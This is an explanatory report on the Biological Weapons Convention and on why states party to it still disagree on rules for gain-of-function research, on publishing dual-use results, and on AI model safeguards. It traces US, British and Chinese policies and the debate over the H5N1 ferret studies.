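# Why shared treaty commitments often fail to produce agreement on dual-use research rules: the Biological Weapons Convention and AI model safeguards

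## What the Biological Weapons Convention commits states to

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is a treaty under which states give up biological weapons, meaning disease-causing organisms or toxins used against people, animals or plants. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. No earlier treaty among many countries had prohibited a whole class of weapons of mass destruction. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had outlawed the use of biological weapons in war but did not ban building or storing them, which the BWC does. The BWC has fifteen articles and no expiry date.

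Almost every state has joined the convention. The *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), a guide from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs for governments still outside the treaty, lists 189 parties. The newest, Comoros and Kiribati, joined in 2025. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed but not ratified, so they are not parties. Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have not signed.

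Joining the Biological Weapons Convention costs little and brings few duties. UNODA estimates that Djibouti would contribute $21 and Israel $11,922 to the treaty's running expenses. Near-universal membership is therefore good evidence that governments reject biological weapons, but much weaker evidence that they would accept a burdensome rule about their own laboratories.

### The main articles

Under Article I, each party undertakes "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological agents or toxins of a type, or in a quantity, that has no peaceful justification, such as preventing disease or protecting people against it. The same ban covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict. The list of banned acts does not mention use, but the parties declared in 1996 that use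 also violates the Convention, according to the treaty summary by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

Article III prohibits a party from transferring the banned items to any recipient, directly or indirectly, and from helping, encouraging or inducing any state, group of states or international organisation to acquire them. The article has no licensing system and no list of goods. The parties have added some detail at their review conferences, held about every five years to examine how the treaty is working. Alexanian, Berman and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* that three of these conferences called for "effective national export controls". Each government still had to decide what made a control effective.

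Under Article IV, each party must take the national measures necessary to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on its territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. This article bears most directly on research, because almost any rule about what a laboratory may do is a national measure. The obvious minimum is a criminal law against private weapon-making. Beyond that, each state decides for itself what is necessary. UNODA notes that legal systems differ and that implementation is at each state's discretion. A party also does not have to set up a national authority to oversee implementation, as it would under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997. Since 2006 the parties have only encouraged one another to name a contact point, who coordinates implementation at home and prepares the country's yearly reports.

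Under Article V, the parties undertake to consult one another and cooperate in solving problems. Under Article VI, a party that suspects a breach can complain to the United Nations Security Council, and every party undertakes to cooperate with any investigation the Council opens. The Council's five permanent members each have a veto. Neither article created an inspectorate, and negotiations on a protocol that would have added one collapsed in 2001. The parties did agree in 1986 to exchange yearly reports on laboratories, disease outbreaks and related matters, known as confidence-building measures.

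Article X commits the parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful biology, and gives each a right to take part in it. They must also carry out the treaty in a way that avoids hampering one another's economic and technological development. These commitments can conflict with Article III. A government that blocks the sale of laboratory equipment can cite its duty under Article III not to help anyone acquire weapons, while the government that wanted the equipment can cite its right under Article X to peaceful exchange. In August 2026, transfer controls were still among the most contested points in the Working Group that the parties set up in 2022 to recommend ways of strengthening the Convention, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

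The treaty's text is hard to change because an amendment needs acceptance by a majority of the parties, and even then it binds only the states that accept it. States have therefore elaborated on the text mostly through "additional understandings" agreed at review conferences. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, the UN's public page on the treaty, distinguishes understandings that interpret or define a provision from those that give instructions or recommendations for carrying it out.

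### The general purpose criterion

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention defines what it bans by purpose rather than by a list of forbidden germs. Under a test known as the general purpose criterion, whether an agent is banned depends on its type, its quantity and the purpose for which it is held. The same vial would be lawful in a vaccine institute and unlawful in a weapons programme. A hospital laboratory can easily justify keeping a few samples to check diagnostic tests, but it could not justify a warehouse full of the same organism.

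Article I's purpose test does not go out of date as a list of agents would, nor can anyone evade it by producing something slightly different from what is listed. The article also applies to agents "whatever their origin or method of production", and the parties have repeatedly confirmed this breadth. The BWC Review Conference's 1996 *Final Document* reaffirms that the treaty covers agents "naturally or artificially created or altered" and that Article I applies to developments in genetic engineering and genome studies. Working papers of the BWC Seventh Review Conference (2011) repeat an earlier declaration that the Convention is "comprehensive in its scope". That conference then declared that Article I applies to all relevant scientific developments in the life sciences and other fields, which plainly include computing.

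Alexanian and colleagues argue that the Convention covers synthetic nucleic acids, the DNA and RNA that companies build to order from digital sequences. They start from the rule that treaty terms take their ordinary meaning in the light of the treaty's purpose. The preamble gives that purpose as excluding "completely" the possibility of biological agents being used as weapons, and an exception for synthetic agents would defeat it. They add that when drafters choose very general terms, later readers should apply those terms to later technology. Finally, they argue that international law is neutral between technologies unless a text provides otherwise, citing the International Court of Justice's application of existing law on the use of force to nuclear weapons. None of these arguments depends on who or what designed the sequence, so they also apply to agents designed with artificial intelligence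 (AI). NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) explicitly counts AI-designed pathogens among the things the Convention covers.

NTI's *Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025), an entry in a competition for younger specialists, praises the criterion's breadth but argues that technology is outpacing the definition and leaving an "accountability vacuum". Mely Caballero-Anthony, a professor of international relations in Singapore, writes in UNODA's *The Biological Weapons Convention at 50* (2025) that the treaty's current provisions do not comprehensively address synthetic biology or dual-use research, and that the treaty could become ineffective without specific guidelines.

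The two camps are mostly addressing different questions. The defenders of the criterion are right about its scope, since it is difficult to think of a designed agent that would fall outside Article I if someone meant it as a weapon. But the criterion can distinguish weapons from medicines only once the purpose is known, and it provides no way to find that out. It also gives almost no guidance on a project with an honest purpose and a dangerous result. One state could argue that no peaceful aim justifies making a particular agent at all, and the phrase "no justification" leaves room for that reading. Another could answer that the aim is a vaccine, which is an obvious justification, and the text does not settle which state is right.

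### Research that could help or harm

Most of the trouble concerns dual-use research, meaning research done for peaceful ends whose results or products could also be used to cause harm. Much of modern biology fits that description to some degree. For example, learning how a disease spreads helps doctors stop it, but might also help someone spread it.

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. It includes much routine work, such as engineering bacteria to make insulin for people with diabetes. The dispute is over the small portion that makes pathogens more dangerous, for example so that scientists can learn which natural changes to watch for. People can argue about "gain-of-function" for a long time without actually disagreeing if they don't say which kind of research they mean.

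Biosafety practices and containment measures, such as gloves, air filters and training, prevent accidental exposure to biological agents or their accidental release. Biosecurity measures, such as locks, stock records and staff checks, protect agents, materials and information against theft, misuse and deliberate release. A laboratory can be good at one and poor at the other. Spanish, one of the treaty's official languages, commonly uses a single word, *bioseguridad*, for both.

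Governments also adopted biosafety and biosecurity rules at different times and for different reasons. Caballero-Anthony writes that biosafety laws appeared in Asia in the 1990s, mainly because of worries about genetically modified organisms. Many countries there added biosecurity measures only after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease, in 2002. A law that a ministry regards as its way of addressing biological weapons may therefore have been written to regulate crops.

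AI extends the dual-use problem, because a model that helps a biologist design a better vaccine may also help someone with worse intentions. An increasing amount of biology is *in silico* research, done wholly by computer, including the design of biological sequences. AI model safeguards are measures that limit harmful use of a model, and there are four main kinds. In a capability test, the developer or an outside evaluator measures how much a model helps with dangerous tasks, ideally compared with what a person could do without it. Developers can also train a model to refuse certain requests, often adding a separate filter that screens questions and answers. They can remove hazardous material from the training data so that the model has less chance to learn it. Finally, they can limit the release of the weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves.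 A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can monitor customers and cut them off. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and change it, including retraining it until it no longer refuses, and nobody can recall the copies.

The general purpose criterion covers a weapon that someone makes with the help of such a model. Article I does not obviously apply to the model itself, because a general-purpose AI system is neither a biological agent nor equipment designed for hostile use. One government might decide that Article IV obliges it to control what models will do, while another might decide that its criminal law is enough. No treaty sets a standard for any of the four safeguards.

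### The four parts of a concrete rule

A ban like the one in Article I sets out what a government must avoid, but a laboratory director reviewing a research proposal needs a concrete rule. Such a rule specifies the activity it covers, the threshold at which that activity becomes serious enough for the rule to apply, who decides, and how compliance is checked.

Suppose two neighbouring states belong to the BWC, take it seriously, and have each written their own rule for risky biological research.

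| Part of the rule | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Activity covered | Work with any organism on a government list | Any project that could foreseeably yield a more dangerous organism, listed or not |
| Threshold | A danger to human health | A danger to people, livestock or crops |
| Who decides | The laboratory's own safety committee | A national agency |
| How compliance is checked | The laboratory files a yearly report | Inspectors visit without notice |

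Now a team in each country proposes the same project to develop a better vaccine for a cattle disease. The virus is not on State A's list and does not infect people, so the team there can start immediately without telling anyone outside the building. The team in State B must apply to the agency, wait for an answer and then expect inspectors. Both governments can truthfully say that the purpose is peaceful and that they fully accept Article I. State B may think State A is reckless, since the virus could spread across the border. State A may think State B is holding back vaccine research, and may argue that Article X supports its own position. Neither can show that the other has broken the treaty.

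The Convention specifies very little about the same four parts. It defines the forbidden activity by its purpose, and its threshold is a lack of justification, not a quantity. Each state makes decisions at home, and the Security Council decides if another state complains. There are no routine checks. A treaty can add specifics to a purpose test. The Chemical Weapons Convention also defines toxic chemicals broadly, but its parties added schedules, which list the chemicals subject to verification measures.

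Alexanian and colleagues argue that Articles III and IV oblige states to control synthetic DNA and RNA, and that states should do so through screening, in which the companies that make the sequences check both the order and the customer. The case for some kind of control is strong. Their recommendations include explicit recognition by the parties that screening is consistent with the Convention, a forum for working out best practice, and harmonised national controls. Much of this would be unnecessary if the duty to control synthetic DNA and RNA already specified how to do it. Parties would still have to agree which orders the rule covers, which sequences should raise an alarm, who reviews a doubtful customer and who audits the companies.

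Treaty consensus means that states have formally accepted the same general commitment, by joining a treaty or adopting a common text. It may help them agree on specific rules, because parties to a treaty share a vocabulary and a calendar of meetings, and have already accepted that the subject concerns all of them. But it may also do little, because a commitment that leaves all four parts open is easy to accept. The 189 parties may have been able to join precisely because the text did not make them choose. *Biological weapons and health security threats*, Filippa Lentzos's survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes both sides at the treaty's fiftieth anniversary in 2025. The norm was strong, but turning it into institutions that work had proved very difficult.

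If states' commitment to the BWC predicted their research rules, they should have moved closer together over fifty years on which experiments need special control, what scientists may publish, how laboratories should operate and who may inspect them. Whether shared commitments lead to shared rules also matters for AI, where governments are still deciding whether a broad declaration is a useful first step towards common safeguards.

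## Deciding which experiments are too dangerous

The United States has belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention since the treaty took effect in 1975. Its duties under the Convention did not change between October 2014 and July 2026, but its government took five positions on gain-of-function research in that period, starting with a partial halt to new grants and ending with a ban on federal funding. Britain and China are also parties, and their laws classify the same experiments by different criteria.

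Nearly every disputed experiment has a peaceful aim, so Article I's purpose test does not settle these differences. Each government has to judge how likely an altered pathogen is to escape and whether the knowledge is worth that risk. Experts disagree about both.

### The American rules from 2014 to 2025

The dispute began in earnest after two teams made a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, 39 researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days. Their self-imposed pause lasted about a year and ended country by country. Three leading flu researchers called for work to resume because the conditions for it "have been met in some countries" and were close in others, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, a 2025 review.

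On 17 October 2014, the U.S. government (2014) paused new federal funding for projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful or more transmissible in mammals by the respiratory route. Scientists could still test natural strains unless they expected the tests themselves to have that effect, and an agency head could make an exception for urgent work on public health or national security. The pause covered far less than the term "gain of function", which the U.S. government (2014) applied, in questions and answers published a month later, to any modification that gives a biological agent "new or enhanced activity".

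Officials expected to replace the pause with a policy in less than a year, but it took them almost 27 months. The U.S. government's *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017) introduced the term "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen". It covered pathogens that were likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people, were likely to be highly virulent, and resulted from someone increasing their transmissibility or virulence. It excluded natural strains and strains that came out of disease surveillance or vaccine production.

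The 2017 guidance recommended that federal agencies fund such work only if it met eight principles, but it did not bind them or ban any research. The two most important principles were that the potential benefits had to justify the risks and that no safer method could answer the same question equally well. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the main federal funder of research on pandemic threats, put the guidance into practice through its *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017). The framework required reviewers to take "extra care" with projects likely to have any of seven results, such as a wider range of hosts or resistance to treatment. Nearly the same seven results became grounds for prohibition in 2026. The 2017 item on defeating immunity covered only work "without clinical or agricultural justification", a qualification the 2026 list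 omits.

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) would have merged this guidance with older rules on dual-use research, using two categories:

- **Category 1** covered listed agents. A project fell into it if scientists could reasonably anticipate one of nine results and if someone could then misapply the work with little or no modification. The laboratory's own review committee and the funding agency would assess it.
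- **Category 2** covered work expected to create or use a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. A panel at department level would assess it as well.

The 2024 policy also lowered the severity threshold to "moderate to severe disease." Reviewers could still approve a project in either category if they judged that the benefits justified the risks.

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long argued for stricter controls, gave this policy an A minus and told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) of the *New York Times* that it was much clearer than the old guidance. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, an opinion article called it the "clearest set of rules in the world" for such science but objected that it applied only to federally funded research.

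The 2024 policy never took effect. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to start, President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. He accused the Biden administration of recklessness, ordered the suspension of federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research", and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The office took more than 14 months. Institutions had already prepared for the 2024 rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In another report from summer 2025, the Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises Congress, could not tell whether the older rules still governed the research that the 2024 policy would have covered.

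The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest US funder of medical research, suspended 40 projects. About half involved tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so few specialists regard it as a pandemic threat. The 2024 policy had explicitly left the tuberculosis bacterium off its Category 1 list. Some of the other suspended projects used no pathogens and studied the antibodies people make against deadly viruses.

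### The policy of July 2026

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, ends federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Research falls under the ban if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms (hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules);
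2. disrupting useful immunity to the agent, or the effect of a vaccine against it;
3. making the agent resistant to prevention or treatment, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
7. generating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

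The work must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", which the policy defines as substantial harm to at least one critical area or system, including public health, agriculture, the economy, national security and the environment. Even without a pandemic, a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system would count, and so might trade losses in an important farm commodity. The harm can also be an information hazard, meaning knowledge that is dangerous to spread. The definition does not list agents, so it could cover any microbe or toxin that can hurt a living thing, depending on how someone judges the consequences.

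The category below the ban, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that could lead to one of the seven outcomes and to serious consequences. Agencies may fund it only after a new independent review body has examined it and advised that it falls outside the ban. Whether a project is forbidden or reviewable therefore depends on whether it poses a "substantial risk" of an outcome or only some potential for one. The policy defines potential as a likelihood that relevant experts would consider non-trivial, but it does not define substantial risk, so two conscientious panels could easily classify the same project differently.

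The reviewers' task has also changed. Under the 2017 framework, a panel could approve the creation of an enhanced pathogen if the case for it was good enough. Under the 2026 policy, a project's risk mitigation plan must ensure that no dangerous gain-of-function research takes place. The policy addresses benefits mainly in a footnote, under which the value of research that contributes to vaccines and treatments "should be weighed" against its possible harm. It is unclear how reviewers can weigh benefits and also apply a flat ban.

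The lead scientist first decides whether a proposal meets either definition and must attest to that decision in writing. If the proposal might meet one, a committee of at least five experts at the institution helps assess the risks and benefits. A designated official certifies every application, and the funding agency rechecks the statements. The review body serves the whole federal government, and its members must include specialists in microbiology, biosafety, law enforcement and ethics, among other fields. It should finish a review within 90 days where feasible, or 30 days in emergencies and cases critical to national security. It must also publish a yearly report.

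The review body may also audit a random sample of up to 25% of negative attestations each year. In these statements, researchers declare that their work falls outside the definitions, so a mistaken or dishonest answer would otherwise go unnoticed. Because the audits are optional, the body could comply with the policy by auditing none.

Penalties are heavier than before. A scientist whose work may have become too dangerous under the rules must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Institutions and researchers who break the rules can lose their current federal grants and be barred from new life sciences funding for up to five years. Each grant must also make compliance "material" to payment under the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue people who obtain its money dishonestly.

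For work abroad, the policy also restricts funding based on where the research is done and who does it, largely regardless of the experiment. Federal agencies may not fund any life sciences research in a "country of concern", or by an institution or individual of concern elsewhere outside the United States. The 2025 order named China as an example of such a country, so both a harmless study of soil bacteria and work on influenza are ineligible there. Before funding research in other countries, an agency must be satisfied that the laboratory meets American biosafety and biosecurity standards.

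The policy also "encourages global cessation" of dangerous gain-of-function research, whoever pays for it, but the United States has not itself outlawed that research. The domestic ban covers only federally funded work, and it exempts purely computational work unless an entity of concern is involved. According to a footnote, stopping all such research in the United States would take further legislation. Universities with federal grants must report privately funded work of this kind every year. The policy "strongly" encourages them to prevent it but does not require them to.

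Agencies had 90 days to set up the review body and 120 days to issue guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the suspended projects on hold until both exist.

### How Britain and China draw the line

British regulators start from containment. Great Britain's Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014 apply to anyone who genetically modifies a microorganism in a laboratory, whoever funds the work. The organisation responsible assesses the risk to human health and the environment and assigns the work to one of four classes, from negligible to high risk, each with a matching level of containment. Work in the two highest-risk classes cannot start without the consent of the regulators, chiefly the Health and Safety Executive, which oversees workplace safety generally.

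The British regulations focus on whether the laboratory can contain the organism. They do not list forbidden results or require applicants to prove that the research is worth doing. They implement a 2009 European Union directive, which uses the same four classes and also applies in the Netherlands, where one of the ferret studies took place. EU members can add stricter rules.

China regulates dangerous biological research as part of national security. Its Biosecurity Law, adopted in October 2020, contains a general ban on biotechnology research that endangers public health or damages ecosystems. The law also sorts projects into high, medium and low risk, and ministries set the detailed lists and standards. Only organisations legally established in China may carry out high-risk and medium-risk projects, and they must first obtain approval or register the work. Experiments with highly pathogenic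 microbes require official approval and must take place in high-containment facilities.

Chinese law is broader than the American policy in that it also covers privately funded research, but it is less specific. A virologist cannot tell from the general ban whether a particular gain-of-function project is forbidden or only needs a permit, because that depends on the officials who grade the risk.

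### One experiment under seven rules

Suppose a university team wants to find out whether a flu virus that mostly infects birds could start spreading through the air between mammals. The team would alter the virus and study it in a high-containment laboratory, hoping to help health authorities recognise a dangerous natural strain early. The team applies for public funding.

| Rule | Verdict | What decides it |
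|---|---|---|
| US pause, 2014 | No new federal money without an exception | The project would make influenza more transmissible in mammals |
| US guidance, 2017 | Possible after department-level review | Whether the virus would probably spread widely among people and be highly virulent, and whether the benefits justify the risks |
| US policy, 2024 (never in force) | Possible after department-level review | Much the same, but moderate disease is enough |
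| US order, 2025 | Suspended | The project seeks greater transmissibility and could have serious consequences |
| US policy, 2026 | No federal money | The project seeks two of the seven outcomes and could seriously harm public health |
| British regulations, 2014 | Possible with regulators' consent | Whether containment matches the risk |
| Chinese law, 2020 | Possible with official approval, unless officials apply the general ban | How officials grade the risk |

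In the United States, whether the experiment is allowed depends on who funds it. If a private foundation funds the team at an American university, the 2026 policy does not forbid the experiment, although the university must report it. In Britain and China, the source of the money makes no difference. An American agency may not fund a team in China, even for a version of the project that involves no dangerous virus.

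The purpose of the work also matters more under some rules than others. If the team had altered the virus to grow better for vaccine production, the 2017 guidance would have exempted the result. The 2026 policy does not prohibit the development of "essential medical products", but it has no equivalent exemption for a category of experiments, and someone would have to decide whether this project qualified as developing one. Under the British regulations, the vaccine strain would go through the same risk assessment as any other.

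### How likely an accident is

Some of the disagreement is about how likely an experiment is to start a pandemic. In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, argued in the journal *mBio* for a moratorium on creating new pandemic pathogens. They used US records of work with regulated pathogens to estimate that each laboratory at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, had about a 0.2% chance per year of a laboratory-acquired infection. They multiplied this by the chance that one infected worker would start a global outbreak, which ranged from 5% to 60% across different models. The result was a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for every year that one laboratory did this work.

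They then multiplied by the number of people such a pandemic might kill and got between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. Most of that range comes from the assumed fatality rate, which runs from 1% to 60% because nobody knows how lethal a virus that does not yet exist would be.

Ron Fouchier, who had led the ferret study at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, challenged these assumptions in January 2015 in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He calculated that each worker in his laboratory had a one in 10 million chance of infection per year, or one in a million for all ten workers combined. He estimated that a worker would become infected and pass the virus to someone else about once in 33 billion years.

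In *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time* (2015), Lynn Klotz of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, compared two estimates of the rate of undetected or unreported laboratory infections. Klotz used statistics from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to estimate two such infections per 1,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2% a year. At that rate, a single laboratory would have one every 500 years. Fouchier's rate is 2,000 times lower, or one every million years.

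Fouchier calculated the risk of infection per person with access to a laboratory. In their *Reply* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby objected that such people vary widely in how much time they spend there, and preferred to calculate the risk per hour worked. One set of US government laboratories had three known infections in 634,500 hours, or about a 1% chance of infection for every 2,000 hours, roughly one person's full-time work for a year. That is 100,000 times Fouchier's figure per worker, although the comparison is unfair to him to the extent that his ten workers were not in the laboratory full time.

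Fouchier's number also depended on how much he thought his laboratory's extra precautions reduced the risk. The laboratory did take these precautions, and Dutch and American government inspectors had examined the facility. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that the observed infection rate already reflected vaccination and prompt treatment in many laboratories. They added that nobody can know before an experiment whether existing drugs and vaccines will work against what it produces.

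Both estimates are uncertain. Lipsitch and Inglesby's rate is based on only three infections, in laboratories that handled many different pathogens, so it may well overstate the danger in a specially equipped flu laboratory. But those infections were observed, whereas no laboratory has run long enough to confirm Fouchier's rate of one infection in a million years, and a single human error can defeat several precautions at once. Fouchier's estimate therefore probably needs more justification.

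Agreement on the rate might not have ended the argument. In *Combined Public Comments* (2015), a set of submissions published by NIH, Klotz complained that Fouchier had ignored his main calculation, which used Fouchier's own low probability to estimate potential deaths. A very small chance can still be unacceptable if the harm is large enough, and better accident statistics would not show how large is too large. In his answer to Klotz, Fouchier (2015) argued instead that many of the same safety arguments apply equally to natural pathogens, so they are no reason to restrict one line of research. That is true of the locks and air filters but less convincing about the consequences, since a worker who catches a circulating flu adds a case to an existing outbreak, while a worker who catches a new flu might start an outbreak.

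### What the research is worth

The dispute over benefits is just as old and has even less data behind it. Supporters argue that experiments show which changes would make a natural virus dangerous, so that surveillance teams know what to look for and vaccine developers can start early. Opponents doubt that natural viruses will evolve the same changes a laboratory happened to find, and they argue that there are other ways to learn. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, based their case on the Nuremberg Code, the statement of research ethics that followed the trials of Nazi doctors. On their reading, an experiment that endangers human life is justified only if its humanitarian benefits outweigh the risk and no safer method could provide them.

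For *High Risk Research* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, reviewed 18 articles and reports and interviewed eight experts. There was broad agreement that the research carries risks and has taught scientists something about how pathogens infect and spread, but not on whether it has led directly to vaccines or treatments. Four experts thought it had helped, and one gave the example of quickly growing the COVID-19 virus in cells to test a vaccine. The other four disagreed. One argued that developers respond to threats found in nature, and that a dangerous mutation made in a laboratory may never arise naturally.

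The even split does not measure opinion across the field, because GAO chose its experts for their range of views. None of the literature GAO reviewed identified an outbreak or illness that had definitively resulted from this research. One expert nonetheless believed "beyond a reasonable doubt" that it had caused the COVID-19 pandemic, while others thought a natural origin plausible. A government that accepts that expert's view will want a ban, while one that rejects it may think a ban would give up useful science to prevent an accident that has never happened.

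Reactions to the 2026 policy divided roughly along these lines. Its supporters stressed clarity and independence. HHS's preparedness office, ASPR, described it in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* as "a single, clear standard" in place of several subjective ones. Huxiu reports that NIH director Jay Bhattacharya was pleased that funding agencies would no longer judge their own work.

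Even though Lipsitch had wanted tighter rules for more than a decade and had liked the 2024 version, he told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the ways officials could implement the new policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy was meant to discourage all infectious disease research. She also saw a practical problem with asking scientists to declare results in advance, since they often do an experiment precisely because they cannot predict the results.

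The American Society for Microbiology, the field's main professional body, warned that shutting down such broadly defined research "will impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats". Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said the money should go into safer facilities and training, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a news report from CIDRAP at the University of Minnesota. But he saw the policy as a step towards holding the rest of the world to American standards.

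Hospital infection specialists were also divided. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the consultant Brenna Doran asked what specific gap another oversight committee would fill, while fellow consultant Vangie Dennis praised the policy's emphasis on oversight and transparency. The suspended tuberculosis projects are good evidence for the critics' complaint that the policy is vague. Their wider claim that the country will be less prepared depends on benefits that GAO's experts could not agree on.

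### The missing international definition

No review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention has defined gain-of-function research or set a threshold above which it becomes unacceptable. The parties' declarations of 1996 and 2011 on the scope of Article I left decisions about peaceful research to each government. The yearly meetings between review conferences are mainly for discussion and do not appear to have produced a definition either.

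The U.S. government's 2017 guidance committed it to engage other countries and encourage "harmonized policy guidance". Three years later, Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) were still calling for a "significant effort to establish a common international approach" in *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*.

To agree on a shared definition, governments would have to choose between accident estimates that differ 2,000-fold, or settle on a procedure that doesn't require that choice. The definition would also have to fit laws that work differently, since Britain checks containment, China grades risk and the United States attaches conditions to its grants. The 2026 US policy is a poor starting point for negotiation. It seeks a worldwide end to research that fits the American definition, while refusing to fund any life sciences work in the countries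 it lists as a concern. Chinese officials have little reason to adopt a definition that American scientists find vague and that the US government must review within four years.

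## Deciding what may be published

Rules on funding apply before an experiment begins, but by the autumn of 2011 the two ferret studies were complete, the laboratories had met their safety requirements, and both teams wanted to publish. Governments then had to decide whether the results could be published. The conflict between Articles III and X of the Biological Weapons Convention applies to papers as well as equipment, and the treaty has no rule for a paper that could help both a vaccine developer and a weapon-maker.

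Ron Fouchier announced his team's airborne strain at a flu conference in Malta in September 2011. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin led the other study, with colleagues in Tokyo. Both teams worked with H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infected people but had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. They used ferrets because flu in ferrets resembles human flu in some respects. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

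### The American request to withhold details

NIH had paid for both studies, so American officials had a reason to review the manuscripts before publication. They consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee that advises the government on research others could misuse. On 20 December 2011 NIH announced the board's advice to publish the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reproduces that announcement and most of the other official statements in the dispute.

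The board made its recommendation unanimously. Its members wrote in *Science* in January 2012 that the recommendation was unprecedented in the life sciences, but that the possible harm was unusually large. They thought most of the benefit lay in the warning that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, which a journal could print without the method.

The board could only advise, and the Department of Health and Human Services passed its advice to the authors and editors as a non-binding recommendation. The government also promised to work out a secure way to share the details with people who had a legitimate need for them. Without such a system, a laboratory checking poultry for dangerous strains would also be refused the data.

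### The meeting in Geneva

The World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012. They included the two lead researchers, specialists in influenza and public health, and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. Under tight security, they read the full and censored versions of each paper. WHO had asked them for practical solutions to two problems, access to the findings and the handling of the altered viruses, and had told them to leave the wider arguments for later.

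Experts at UN-organized talks on flu virus research agreed that censoring the papers was "not viable". Health laboratories could use the genetic data to recognise worrying changes in natural viruses, and nobody had a way to send the data only to them. Some participants also said that removing the details would not hide much, because both teams had used familiar methods and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. The group preferred full publication "from a public health perspective", once officials had prepared the public and reviewed the safety and security questions. It was better to delay the whole papers than to publish parts of them quickly, according to UN News' *Experts decide to delay publication of flu virus research after UN-organized talks* (2012).

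The Dutch government accepted the health argument but thought the assessment also had to cover security. On 7 March, six ministers and state secretaries wrote to parliament that no experts on security or non-proliferation had attended the Geneva meeting. Their letter is in *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), the papers on bird flu from the Tweede Kamer, the lower house. They wanted someone to assess how much full publication would help a weapon-maker and weigh that against the health benefits. They added that the participants in Geneva could discuss the details of the Dutch research only because the government had issued an export licence with strict conditions.

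### The board's second vote

NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March 2012. Kawaoka and Fouchier had revised their papers, and the board also heard from flu specialists, saw unpublished data on how the virus was spreading, and received a classified security briefing. This time it voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications (NSABB, *Findings and Recommendations*, 2012).

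Twelve members concluded that Fouchier's paper did not describe a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between mammals, and so would not be immediately useful to anyone planning harm. The other six thought that it appeared to describe such a virus.

They disagreed about the benefits much as scientists disagreed about the research itself. The minority added that watching for the mutations found in the laboratory could distract surveillance teams from more important ones, and that existing surveillance was too weak to catch a highly transmissible flu before it spread, whatever scientists knew about its genes.

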